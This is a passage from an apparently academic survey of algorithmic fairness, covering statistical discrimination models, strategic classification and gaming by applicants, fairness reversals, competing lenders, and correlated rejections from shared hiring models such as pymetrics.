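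Equal opportunity equalizes only the first of these chances, but Zhu (2023), in *The Impact of Equal Opportunity on Statistical Discrimination*, proved that this can be enough in Coate and Loury's model. Suppose an employer must hire 70% of the qualified people in each group and wants to hire as few unqualified people as possible. It starts with the applicants who have the best test results and works down. If the test works equally well for both groups, the employer reaches 70% at the same test result in both, so it also hires the same share of unqualified people from each group, even though the rule doesn't require this.

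Zhu's ideal rule would immediately narrow the gap between the groups' hiring rates, then lead the market to settle only in a state where the groups are equal and the rule is no longer needed. Equal opportunity meets both conditions, but demographic parity meets only the first because the market can also settle in a patronizing equilibrium.

However, both groups can end up equal by doing badly. If group B made up 80% of the applicants in the 40% and 20% example, employers under an equal opportunity rule would apply the strict standard to everyone. They would hire 16% of group A instead of 52%, and still only 8% of group B. The qualified share of group A would then fall to 20%. This meets both of Zhu's requirements, since the gap narrows and the groups end up equal, but nobody in group B gains anything.

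To enforce equal opportunity, a regulator has to calculate what share of the qualified applicants an employer hired. That requires knowing how many of the rejected applicants were qualified, which nobody finds out. Zhu proposes using the employer's own predictions. If an algorithm gives each of 100 rejected applicants a 30% chance of being qualified, about 30 of them probably are. This works because a regulator can inspect an algorithm, but not a manager's private opinions. The predictions have to be accurate, though Zhu showed that small errors in them do only limited damage.

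The regulator also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Employers who cannot see an applicant's group may use something closely related to it, such as neighbourhood, and hold people from one area to a stricter standard. Zhu proved that, without data on group membership, no rule can always meet both requirements. A market with discrimination and a market without it can produce identical data, and a rule that depends only on the data must treat them alike.

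### When the test works better for one group

Zhu's result fails if the same evidence means different things in different groups, as in the earlier example of groups C and D, where equal opportunity held but fewer members of D became qualified.

Komiyama and Shimao showed that equal error rates still equalize the groups in such cases, provided that qualifying is equally hard for both and the job is worth the same to both. But the employer may have to throw away information. Suppose 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in one group pass a test, compared with 75% and 25% in the other. The employer can't make the test more accurate for the second group by changing its hiring rule, but it can make hiring less accurate for the first group by randomly hiring 81% of those who pass and 19% of those who fail. People in the first group then have about the same chance of a job as those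 in the second, 75% if they are qualified and 25% if they aren't. This reduces their reward for qualifying from 80% of the job's value to 50%.

To see how large this effect might be, Komiyama and Shimao simulated a firm that hires young Americans without seeing their grades. They used survey data on 2,028 white and 782 Black people, and counted someone as qualified if their grade point average was at least 3.0. The firm predicted who was qualified from other information, such as school records and behaviour, and its predictions were more accurate for white applicants. The simulation assumed that people decide whether to become qualified by comparing the effort required with the reward.

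| Rule | Gap between the groups' qualified shares | Total benefit per applicant, firm and applicants together | Firm's share of that benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 9.8 points | $2,339 | $1,614 |
| Same cut-off for everyone | 8.8 points | $2,305 | $1,597 |
| Demographic parity | 12.8 points | $2,411 | $1,565 |
| Equal error rates | 0 points | $1,412 | $1,004 |

Requiring equal error rates removed the gap but reduced the total benefit by 40%, because the firm had to make its predictions for white applicants as inaccurate as those for Black applicants. Demographic parity widened the gap. It slightly increased the total benefit, probably because it led the firm to set a stricter standard for white applicants, which gave more of them a reason to qualify.

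The survey data show only how well a firm could predict grades. Any effect of a hiring rule on applicants' effort comes from the model, which assumes that costs are the same for both groups and spread evenly. The 40% loss also depends on how much worse the predictions are for one group. A firm that collected better information about Black applicants could equalize the error rates with a smaller loss.

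### Institutions that want to change behaviour

So far, the employer has wanted only to profit from applicants, and someone else has imposed the fairness rule. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) found in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* that an institution with a different aim would choose equal error rates on its own.

In one model, a court wants as little crime as possible. A person deciding whether to commit a crime weighs what she would gain against how much more likely the court would be to convict her than if she obeyed the law. The court therefore deters the most crime by choosing the standard of evidence that makes this increase in the chance of conviction as large as possible. If evidence is equally reliable for two groups, the same standard is best for both, even if crime is more common in one, and it produces equal error rates for the two groups.

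A court that cared only about reaching the correct verdict would instead convict members of a higher-crime group on weaker evidence, because they would be more likely to be guilty before the court considered any evidence. But innocent members of that group would then also be more likely to be convicted, so they would have less to gain by obeying the law. Jung and colleagues conclude that using the group's crime rate only distorts people's incentives.

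In the 40% and 20% example, someone who wanted as many people as possible to become qualified would also choose the lenient standard for both groups, even though only 20% of group B was qualified at the start.

An employer that wants only profit might also choose the lenient standard, without a fairness rule, if it looked far enough ahead. *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) compares employers that react to the current workforce with employers that anticipate how workers will respond. Leniency towards group B would cost an employer money at first, but once 40% of the group was qualified, the employer would earn as much from B as from A.

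Somerstep and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, employers who anticipate how applicants will respond leave at most a small gap between the groups. For instance, the test must distinguish very well between qualified and unqualified people, and qualifying must cost both groups the same. Employers who only react can leave a large gap in the same market.

The result also holds only if the employer's standard affects the whole workforce, since one lenient employer among many hardly changes workers' incentives. The employer may also have to commit to a standard that it would later prefer to drop. If a bad hire cost nothing, an employer that reacted to the current workforce would hire everybody, and nobody would become qualified. An employer that planned ahead would hire selectively to give people a reason to qualify, but once they had qualified, it would be tempted to hire everybody.

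This extreme case also shows why workers may not benefit when employers plan ahead. When employers hire everybody, workers get the job without paying for any training. Somerstep and colleagues simulated a more complicated market, where skill varied by degree and competition between employers set wages. They found that planning ahead usually made workers more skilled but reduced their average welfare. When the cost of acquiring skill differed between groups, planning ahead did not appreciably change discrimination.

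### Different rewards for the same decision

Equal error rates alone can't equalize two groups if one of them finds it harder to qualify. Penn and Patty propose to change the stakes too, by which they mean how much better a favourable decision is for a person than an unfavourable one. They write about people who decide whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying their taxes or meeting a standard for a benefit. A person complies if the stakes, multiplied by the increase in her chance of a favourable decision, are at least as large as her cost. This gives a formula for each group's base rate:

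base rate = *H*(*r* × (TPR − FPR))

Here *r* is the stakes, TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and *H*(*c*) is the share of the group whose cost of complying is no more than *c*. In the first hiring example, the job was worth 1 and costs were spread evenly from 0 to 2, so the base rate under the lenient standard was *H*(0.8), or 40%. Costs can be negative, because some people would comply even without a reward.

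Penn and Patty work through a case in which the cost of complying follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The average cost is 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. If the decision made no difference to anyone, 50% of X and 16% of Y would comply.

Suppose that, in both groups, people who comply have a 75% chance of a favourable decision and people who don't have a 25% chance. Complying raises a person's chance by 0.5, so if the stakes are 2 for everybody, the expected gain from complying is 1. People comply if their cost is no more than that, and 84% of group X do, but only 50% of group Y. The error rates are equal across the groups, but predictive parity fails because the compliance rates differ.

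| Stakes for X and Y | Share of X and Y that complies | Share of favourable decisions that go to people who comply, in X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 84% and 50% | 94% and 75% |
| 0 and 2 | 50% and 50% | 75% and 75% |
| 2 and 4 | 84% and 84% | 94% and 94% |

The second row is Penn and Patty's solution. It leaves X with no incentive, which makes the proof simple but would be a strange policy. The third row works just as well. The curve for Y is the curve for X moved up by 1, so the groups become equal whenever the stakes for Y are higher by 2.

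Penn and Patty proved that this method works for any two groups, even if the evidence is more reliable for one of them. The institution first equalizes the error rates, making some decisions at random if necessary, which it can do regardless of how many people comply. It then adjusts the stakes until the base rates are equal too. Under Chouldechova's identity, equal error rates and predictive parity conflict only when base rates differ, so the institution can now satisfy both.

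The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. In the third row, a favourable decision is worth twice as much to a member of Y as to a member of X. Penn and Patty point out that means-tested benefits and income-based fines already work somewhat like this. They do not recommend the method for any particular case, and they leave open whether the law would or should allow it.

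How the institution raises the stakes also matters. It could give members of Y a larger reward for a favourable decision or a harsher penalty for an unfavourable one. The two are equivalent in the formula, because only the difference between the outcomes affects what people do. But many people would consider it unfair to fine disadvantaged people twice as much as others.

Lowering the cost of complying for Y would avoid this. If the government could reduce everyone's cost in Y by 1, the two groups would become identical and the stakes could be the same. Penn and Patty reply that institutions often can't observe or change people's private costs, but do routinely set fines and benefits. The institution also can't simply pay people in Y for complying, because it has only imperfect evidence of who complied.

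Nor does the method help when the behaviour in question has already happened. New stakes cannot change a person's past criminal record.

Equal stakes can sometimes produce equal base rates. Suppose costs in group X are still centred on 0 but vary twice as much, so that X has more people with very high costs. Then 84% of each group has a cost below 2, so stakes of 4 for everyone would lead 84% of both groups to comply. Penn and Patty prove that equal stakes can always equalize the base rates if neither group has higher costs across the whole range.

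But the curves may cross where the incentive to comply is negative. If the costs in Y were centred on −1 instead of 1, the curves would cross at −2, and equal stakes could equalize the groups only by punishing people for complying. With no incentive, 50% of X and 84% of Y would comply. The policy would reduce both to 16%.

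## When applicants change their applications to suit the rule

In Coate and Loury's model, applicants can improve their chances only by becoming qualified. Real applicants often find it easier to look more qualified than they are. A student can take a course in exam technique, and a borrower can open extra credit lines because the bank's scoring rule rewards them. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects respond in these ways.

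In the standard model, a firm publishes its rule, and each applicant then decides whether to change her features, the facts about her that the rule uses. She changes them if doing so would get her accepted and acceptance is worth any money, time, effort and risk of getting caught that the change involves. The firm foresees these responses and chooses its rule accordingly.

Researchers call such a change gaming, or manipulation, if it leaves the applicant's qualifications unchanged, and improvement if it makes her more qualified. For example, cheating in an exam is gaming because it raises only the student's mark, while studying is improvement because it also adds to her knowledge.

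### Groups that pay different prices for the same points

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, asked what happens when gaming a classifier is harder for one group than for another. They had in mind the SAT, the American college admissions test, for which wealthier families can more easily get coaching.

In a simple case of the model, real test scores in both group A and group B are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Applicants with a real score of at least 60 are qualified, which is 40% of each group. Coaching adds points to an applicant's score but teaches nothing useful. It costs members of A $50 a point and members of B $100, perhaps because B's members live further away or have to give up paid work. Getting the job is worth $1,000 to everyone, so members of A will buy up to 20 points and members of B up to 10.

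| Cut-off | Qualified people hired from A | Unqualified people hired from A | Qualified people hired from B | Unqualified people hired from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 70 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 80 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

If everyone belonged to A, the firm could set the cut-off at 80, which only people with a real score of at least 60 would pay to reach. Earlier research assumed equal costs and found that a firm anticipating gaming can be almost as accurate as if nobody gamed. With two groups, no single cut-off is right for both. A cut-off of 80 keeps out A's unqualified members but also shuts out members of B with real scores between 60 and 70, who are qualified but cannot afford enough coaching to reach it. If B's members could not afford any coaching, the same cut-off would shut out half of the group's qualified people.

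Hu and colleagues proved that a firm's best cut-off never wrongly rejects anyone from the group with lower costs or wrongly accepts anyone from the other group, however much the firm loses from each kind of mistake. The same holds for rules that use many features, provided that costs rise in proportion to the size of the change. In that case, applicants put their effort into whatever raises their score most per dollar.

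In the example, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the firm, any cut-off from 70 to 80 serves it equally well. But if each extra point is harder to gain at higher scores, the firm does best with the cut-off that suits A, so all its mistakes are rejections of qualified people from B.

An auditor who knew everyone's real score would see that a cut-off of 80 violates equal opportunity, because the firm hires all of A's qualified members but only 75% of B's. But everyone the firm hires is qualified, so predictive parity holds and the firm has no evidence of a mistake.

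### What qualified applicants have to pay

At a cut-off of 70, the firm hires every qualified applicant from both groups, so equal opportunity holds. But a qualified applicant with a real score of 65 must spend $250 to get the job if she is in group A and $500 if she is in group B.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proposes measuring this harm by "social burden", the average amount of money or effort that qualified people would have to spend to be accepted. The average includes people who need to spend nothing and people who would decide that acceptance isn't worth it.

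| Cut-off | Social burden in A | Social burden in B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $0 | $0 |
| 70 | $62.50 | $125 |
| 80 | $250 | $500 |

The paper shows that institutions face a trade-off between accuracy and social burden. In the example, raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 prevents 20 of the 30 bad hires, but some qualified people must now buy coaching that teaches them nothing.

A firm can satisfy all four group measures and still impose unequal burdens. Suppose the law allowed it to use a cut-off of 80 for A and 70 for B. It would hire the 40 qualified people from each group, so acceptance rates, error rates and the quality of its hires would be equal. Yet the burden would be $250 in A and $125 in B. This time A would bear more, even though its coaching is cheaper, because its members would need to buy more points.

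### A subsidy that helps only the firm

One remedy is to pay part of B's coaching costs. Suppose the firm uses a cut-off of 70 because it would rather hire a few unqualified people than miss qualified ones. If it pays half of B's costs, each point costs either group $50, and a cut-off of 80 classifies everyone correctly. If bad hires are expensive enough to justify the subsidy, the firm will pay it and raise the cut-off to 80.

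A member of B with a real score of 65 used to pay $500 for five points and now pays $750 for fifteen. Another member, with a real score of 75, used to pay nothing and now pays $250. Members of A also have to buy more points, and the unqualified ones no longer get the job, so only the firm is better off.

Hu and colleagues proved by example that this can happen. In their example, the test understates B's ability and costs do not rise in a straight line. The firm pays 44% of B's costs and raises its cut-off from about 40 to about 55 out of 100. Without the subsidy, the firm classifies everyone in B correctly. With it, the firm rejects about 5 qualified people per 100 members of B, and nobody in either group is better off. In another of their examples, both groups lose even though the firm considers it twice as bad to reject a qualified person as to accept an unqualified one.

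The harm comes from the higher cut-off, so a firm could avoid it by promising to keep the old one. In the example with $50 points, B's members would then pay half as much as before for the same job, although the firm would also hire some unqualified members.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on what it pays for. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models a subsidy that lowers the cost of recourse (the steps a rejected applicant can take to earn a better decision) but not the cost of gaming. In this model, once the subsidy is large enough, increasing it further narrows the gap between groups in how many people take those steps.

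### When the fairer rule becomes the less fair one

People's responses can also undo a fairness rule when gaming the classifier is equally hard for everyone. In *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) compared classifiers trained only for accuracy with classifiers trained for both accuracy and fairness. They found that the fair classifier can have the larger gap between groups once people respond, which they call a fairness reversal.

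Suppose a firm wants demographic parity but must use one cut-off for everybody. It can narrow the gap in acceptance rates between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group by setting the cut-off higher or lower than usual. Applicants then respond, and each can add up to ten points to their score.

| Rule | Share of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups accepted before responses | Gap | Share accepted after responses | Gap |
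|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cut-off of 60 | 70% and 45% | 25 points | 90% and 80% | 10 points |
| Stricter cut-off of 70 | 30% and 20% | 10 points | 70% and 45% | 25 points |
| More lenient cut-off of 50 | 90% and 80% | 10 points | 95% and 90% | 5 points |

The stricter rule narrows the gap by rejecting people with scores between 60 and 70, who make up 40% of the advantaged group and 25% of the disadvantaged group. They are close enough to the new cut-off to game their way back above it, and when they do, the gap returns. Under the ordinary rule, the people who gain from gaming have scores between 50 and 60, and more of them belong to the disadvantaged group.

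Estornell, Das and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents* (2023). If the fair rule accepts only a subset of the people the ordinary rule would accept, there is always some amount of gaming that produces a reversal. The result covers gaps in acceptance rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. Training tends to produce such a strict rule when the advantaged group is overrepresented just above the ordinary cut-off and the designer gives fairness only moderate weight.

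The theorem does not show that the required amount of gaming is realistic. The fair rule remains fairer if people can hardly change their scores. If they can reach any score, the gaps disappear because both rules accept everyone.

The ranking of the rules by accuracy can reverse too, because a stricter rule is harder to game. If people with a real score of at least 60 are qualified, the cut-off of 70 in the table accepts exactly the qualified people, while the ordinary rule accepts many unqualified ones. The stricter rule also satisfies equal error rates, and its 25-point gap equals the difference in base rates. Supporters of demographic parity would still object, but others might prefer the stricter rule.

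In the 2021 paper, Estornell and colleagues tested single-feature rules on data about reoffending, the bar exam for lawyers and crime in communities. They tried four features from each dataset with three fairness measures, and the fair cut-off was stricter than the ordinary one in 30 of the 36 combinations. With rules that used many features, reversals were common in the bar exam and crime data but did not occur in the reoffending data. The researchers suspect this is because the features that predict reoffending are less closely tied to race.

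The 2023 paper used five datasets. For three of them, Estornell and colleagues report how rules based on two features treated each group before anyone responded:

| Prediction | Groups | Accepted by the ordinary rule | Accepted by the fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Men and women | 63% and 45% | 42% and 39% |
| Low crime in a community | White and non-white | 84% and 26% | 62% and 23% |
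| Passing the bar exam | White and non-white | 64% and 35% | 62% and 51% |

In the income and crime data, the fair rule narrowed the gap mainly by accepting fewer people from the advantaged group, and reversals followed. In the bar exam data, it did so mainly by accepting more non-white people, and it remained fairer over a broad range of gaming. These results fit the theory well, although the crime data describe whole communities rather than applicants.

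A firm might try to prevent reversals by keeping its fairness rule secret. According to *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), secrecy leads applicants to spend more on changes that miss the firm's real standard, and the firm then accepts fewer qualified people. The paper proposes that the firm publish a list of fairness rules it might be using, such as demographic parity and equal error rates, without revealing which one. Applicants gradually infer the rule from the decisions they receive. In experiments, this produced smaller fairness gaps and more acceptances of qualified people than either full disclosure or full secrecy. But applicants in the model get many attempts, while few people apply for the same job or loan often enough to learn the rule.

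### Who studies and who cheats

A stricter rule looks better if applicants can improve their qualifications as well as game the rule. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models applicants who can improve, game or do neither. Improving takes more effort than gaming but tends to raise a score further, and the size of either gain depends partly on luck.

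Suppose again that the job is worth $1,000. Cheating costs $100 and adds between 0 and 10 points, with every amount equally likely. Studying costs $400, adds between 10 and 20 points, and makes the applicant qualified. Someone two points below the cut-off will cheat, because cheating gives her an 80% chance of the job for $100. Someone eight points below it will study, because cheating would give her only a 20% chance. People less than 3 points below the cut-off cheat, those between 3 and 16 points below it study, and those further below do nothing.

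If the cut-off is 60, people with scores between 57 and 60 game the rule. If the firm raises it to 70, they study instead, and people with scores between 67 and 70, most of whom may already be qualified, game the rule. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh proved that, under certain conditions on scores and on how hard it is to game or improve, a firm that anticipates people's responses will choose a higher cut-off than one that doesn't. Unqualified people then game less and qualified people game more. If improving is easy enough, more people of both kinds improve. If it is too hard, the higher cut-off leads only to gaming, as in Hu and colleagues' model.

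Fairness rules can weaken the incentive to improve. A firm that may use a separate cut-off for each group will often satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity by raising the advantaged group's cut-off and lowering the disadvantaged group's. Suppose the lower cut-off falls from 60 to 50. An unqualified member of the disadvantaged group with a score of 52 would have studied under the old cut-off but now gets the job without studying. In the model, such a rule can lead unqualified people in the disadvantaged group to improve less and game more, and can have the opposite effects in the advantaged group. This resembles Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium, and it can happen even if neither studying nor cheating is harder for one group than the other.

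Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also ran simulations based on American credit score statistics. When a firm ignored people's responses, a fairness rule could equalize its decisions but reduce the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. A firm that anticipated the responses could satisfy the same measure while preserving or strengthening that incentive. An auditor who looked only at the fairness measure could therefore miss this difference.

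### Similar people on either side of a cut-off

A hard cut-off violates individual fairness even without gaming, but gaming adds differences in what similar people pay. In the coaching example with a cut-off of 80, a member of A with a real score of 60 can just afford the 20 points she needs, so she pays $1,000 and gets the job. An almost identical applicant with a real score of 59.9 would have to pay $1,005, which he can't afford, so he pays nothing and doesn't get the job.

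Zuo and Khalili (2026) proved in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* that every fixed cut-off causes such jumps, in both decisions and costs, unless it is so low that everyone gets in or so high that nobody can reach it without gaming. But the two applicants end up about equally well off in one respect, because the one who gets the job has paid as much for it as it is worth to her. If gaming were impossible, the jump would occur at a real score of 80, and applicants just either side of it would differ by the full $1,000.

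Zuo and Khalili's remedy is to choose the cut-off at random. Suppose the firm draws a separate cut-off for each applicant, with every value between 70 and 90 equally likely, and tells her what it is before she decides whether to buy points. A member of A then has a 50% chance of the job if her real score is 60 and a 55% chance if it is 61. The average amount that people pay also changes gradually with their real score. A wider range of cut-offs would make the differences between similar people smaller.

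The firm makes more mistakes with a random cut-off, however. A fixed cut-off of 80 classifies everyone in A correctly, whereas the random one wrongly accepts or rejects about 5 of every 100 applicants from the group. Zuo and Khalili show how to find the random rule with the fewest errors for a given level of individual fairness, and how to add demographic parity as a further condition. Applicants may still resent losing a job because they drew a high cut-off.

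Individual fairness can itself encourage gaming. If an employer promises similar decisions to similar people, an applicant can copy someone it has already accepted. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models people who imitate accepted applicants they can observe. How well a person can game the rule then depends on whom she can observe, which would presumably favour applicants who know people in good jobs.

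### How real applicants respond

Research on fairness in strategic classification relies mostly on proofs and simulations. The datasets often describe real people, but those people's responses to the rule are hypothetical. Estornell and colleagues, for instance, used search algorithms to work out how each person could best change their features. Such simulations usually assume that people know the rule and can calculate their best response, so they may exaggerate how precisely applicants game a rule they barely understand.

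There is evidence that people respond to algorithms, as strategic classification assumes. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite a 2025 study by Goergen and colleagues, which found that candidates for jobs and schools present themselves as more analytical when an algorithm assesses them. They also cite research on Uber drivers who coordinate to trigger higher fares. These examples do not show which groups gain from gaming or how often fairness reversals occur in practice.

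Chatbots that write applications could greatly change the cost of gaming. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh give the example of a student who uses generative AI for basic homework. They expect this to cost the same and work equally well however much the student knows. In the coaching example, if a chatbot offered both groups points at $50 each, a cut-off of 80 would be accurate for everyone. At $20 a point, everybody could afford 50 points. Even a cut-off of 100 would then admit people with a real score of 50, so no cut-off could separate the qualified from the unqualified.

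If only members of A used the chatbot, group B could be even worse off. Suppose A's members could now raise their scores by up to 30 points instead of 20. The firm would have to raise its cut-off to 90 to keep out A's unqualified members, which would exclude half of B's qualified members.

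## When several fair firms together produce an unfair market

In the models of gaming, each applicant faces a single firm. Most people can apply to another firm after a rejection, so whether any firm accepts them may matter more than how one firm's rule treats them.

Rules that are each fair can produce an unfair outcome when combined. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) proved this for online advertisers who compete with each other. Suppose an employer bids the same amount to show a job advertisement to every adult, while a toy shop bids more to reach parents. The toy shop will win most of the space on parents' screens, so fewer parents will see the job advertisement.

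In *Fairness under Competition*, Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025) studied lenders that compete for the same borrowers. They define equal opportunity under competition as the condition that borrowers who would repay are equally likely to get at least one offer, whatever their group. The definition assumes that borrowers don't care which lender makes the offer and gain nothing from a second one.

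### Two lenders with the same error rate

Suppose two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of the good borrowers in group A and 10% in group B, so each lender satisfies equal opportunity. Neither has enough data on group A, so both buy the same predictions about it from an outside company. For group B, each lender trains a model on its own data, and the two models make their mistakes independently.

Suppose two lenders each approve 90% of the good borrowers in group A and 90% of those in group B. Both lenders reject the same good borrowers from A, so 10% of A's good borrowers get no offer. In B, the second lender approves 90% of the good borrowers whom the first one rejects, so only 1% get no offer. A good borrower from A is therefore ten times as likely to get no offer, yet an auditor who checked either lender alone would find no difference between the groups.

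Gradwohl and colleagues derive a general formula for this gap. Write β₁ and β₂ for the shares of good borrowers that the two lenders wrongly reject. If their mistakes are independent, both lenders reject a share of β₁β₂. The share is larger if the mistakes tend to fall on the same people. The correlation ρ measures this tendency, and is 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for identical ones. Each lender's decisions about good borrowers have a standard deviation σ, which is the square root of β(1 − β). It follows from the definition of correlation that

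share of good borrowers without an offer = β₁β₂ + ρσ₁σ₂

Because both lenders satisfy equal opportunity, β₁, β₂, σ₁ and σ₂ are the same for both groups. Only the correlation can differ, so subtracting one group's share from the other's leaves

gap between the groups = σ₁σ₂|ρ₀ − ρ₁|

where ρ₀ is the correlation in group A and ρ₁ is the correlation in group B. In the example, σ is 0.3 for both lenders and the correlations are 1 and 0, so the gap is 0.3 × 0.3 × 1, or 9 percentage points.

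The gap would be 10 points if the lenders never wrongly rejected the same person in B. It can't be larger, because no more than 10% of either group's good borrowers can go without an offer. The largest possible gap therefore shrinks as lenders become more accurate. Adding lenders doesn't help group A if they all buy the same predictions. With a third such lender, 90% of A's good borrowers would still get an offer, compared with 99.9% of B's.

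Independent mistakes also harm some people in group B. If each lender wrongly accepts 10% of the bad borrowers in both groups, 10% of A's bad borrowers can get a loan, compared with 19% of B's. Some of those people will be worse off after they default.

### Borrowers who can try only one lender

A gap can also appear when the lenders' mistakes are independent in both groups, if more of one group than the other can apply to both lenders. Suppose everyone in B can apply to both, but only 40% of A can, perhaps because the lenders have fewer branches where members of A live. The other 60% of A can apply to just one. Among good borrowers, 99% of those who can apply to both lenders get an offer, but only 90% of those who can apply to one. Overall, 93.6% of A's good borrowers get an offer, compared with 99% of B's.

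Each lender again satisfies equal opportunity, because the measure compares only the people who apply to that lender. When both lenders have the same error rate β, the gap is β(1 − β) times the difference between the groups in the share of people both lenders serve.

### When correcting each lender widens the gap

Two unfair lenders can also form a fair market. Gradwohl and colleagues give an example in which each lender wrongly rejects 10% of the good borrowers in A and 20% of those in B. The lenders use the same model for A, so they reject the same good borrowers, and 10% get no offer. In B, only half of each lender's mistakes are shared with the other, so 10% get no offer there too.

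Now suppose a regulator requires each lender to satisfy equal opportunity. Each lender complies by accepting, at random, half of the applicants from B whom it would otherwise have rejected. If the two lenders choose independently, only a quarter of the good borrowers from B whom both used to reject still get no offer.

| | Good borrowers each lender wrongly rejects, in A and B | Good borrowers with at least one offer, in A and B |
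|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 10% and 20% | 90% and 90% |
| After the correction | 10% and 10% | 90% and 97.5% |

The correction has made both lenders fair but the market unequal. No good borrower has lost anything and some members of B have gained, so the outcome is worse only if one cares about the gap itself.

In another of their examples, making one lender fair can hurt borrowers. One lender serves groups A and B, and a second serves only B. The second lender never makes a mistake. The first is always right about A but wrongly rejects 10% of B's good borrowers, who then get a loan from the second. Every good borrower therefore gets an offer. If a regulator makes the first lender satisfy equal opportunity, its cheapest response may be to reject 10% of A's good borrowers at random, because accepting more people from B would mean more bad loans. The rejected borrowers from A can't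 get a loan elsewhere, and no good borrower from B is better off.

### The Lending Club experiments

Gradwohl and colleagues simulated competing lenders to see how often corrections backfire, using data on about 890,000 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. Simple models used facts such as loan size, interest rate and the borrower's income to predict whether the borrower would repay in full. The public data include no demographic information, so the researchers used whether a borrower had a mortgage as a stand-in for a protected trait.

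In the first three experiments, two lenders competed for all the borrowers. In the fourth, one lender served everyone and the other served only people with a mortgage, and the researchers corrected only the first lender's model. They ran each setting 500 times and counted how often the correction widened the gap in the whole market.

| How the two lenders differed | 300 training examples | 10,000 training examples | 100,000 training examples |
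|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | about 79% | about 54% | 30.0% |
| Training data | about 79% | about 40% | 15.6% |
| Type of model and training data | about 78% | about 40% | 17.4% |
| Customers served | about 56% | about 8% | 0% |

Correcting each lender usually made the market less equal when there was little training data. With 100,000 examples it usually did not, but it still did in a sizeable minority of runs when the lenders competed for every applicant.

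These percentages do not show how much the gap grew. In the one run that Gradwohl and colleagues report in detail, one lender's own gap fell from 0.6 percentage points to 0.4 and the other's fell from 3.4 to 1.0, while the gap in the market rose from 0.02 points to 0.44, or about four good borrowers in every thousand. If most of the other changes were as small, a regulator might reasonably ignore them. The experiments also used only one dataset, and everyone in it had already received a loan.

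In an earlier lending simulation, *Systemic Fairness* (2023), adding a second lender narrowed the gap between groups. Suppose two lenders make independent mistakes, and each wrongly rejects 10% of the good borrowers in group A and 20% of those in group B. Either lender alone would leave a gap of 10 points. With both, 99% of good borrowers in A and 96% in B get at least one offer, a gap of 3 points. The second lender helps B more because the first wrongly rejects more of B's good borrowers. This is compatible with Gradwohl and colleagues' result, because their formula applies to lenders that have no gap of their own for competition to narrow.

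The lenders in these models don't change their rules or interest rates in response to each other, and the unfairness comes only from how their decisions overlap. An auditor could therefore detect it without knowing anyone's beliefs or bargaining position, but would need records that follow each person across lenders.

### The same people rejected everywhere

If the lenders shared one model for both groups, 90% of good borrowers in each group would get an offer. Equal opportunity under competition would hold, but both lenders would reject the other 10%.

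*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure that detects this. It divides the share of people whom every firm fails by the share expected if the firms' failures were independent. In the example, the shared model fails 10% of good borrowers at both lenders, while independent mistakes would fail only 1% at both, so the measure equals 10. It requires no data on race or sex. Like Fish and Stark, the paper draws on Elizabeth Anderson's relational view of equality to explain why such exclusion matters.

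In tests on three datasets common in fairness research, models trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that each firm adapts to its own task) had mixed effects that depended on how the firms adapted it.

Firms may not need to share a model to reject the same applicants. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to shortlist the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants made no shortlist, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. The calculation did not account for the fact that some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the jobs. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that language models' correlated biases also lead to unequal rates of exclusion.

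Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which screened applicants through the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish current staff in a role from other players, and the model then recommended or rejected each applicant. The vendor reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so a poor performance could count against someone at several firms.

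Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, which was the average rate, about 3% would have got none. Even among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got none. Employers shared 42 of the models, but few people applied to two employers that used the same one, so most of the repeated rejection came from models that were similar but not identical.

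The researchers compared this with an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the difference may come from employers using the same vendor. But the fictitious applicants were designed to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Employers who judged real applicants separately would also tend to reject the same weak ones, so some of the excess rejections might occur without a shared vendor.

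When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 models, each applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for every job. If applicants chose at random among positions that attracted people like them, they would have to apply to 25 for the risk of being rejected by all of them to fall below one in a thousand. If the models' decisions were independent, ten would be enough.

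The same data show that measuring the whole market can hide unfairness that a measure on one classifier detects. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule. But about 11% of individual positions failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. The true figures may be higher, since most applicants did not state their race.

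### When the number of jobs is fixed

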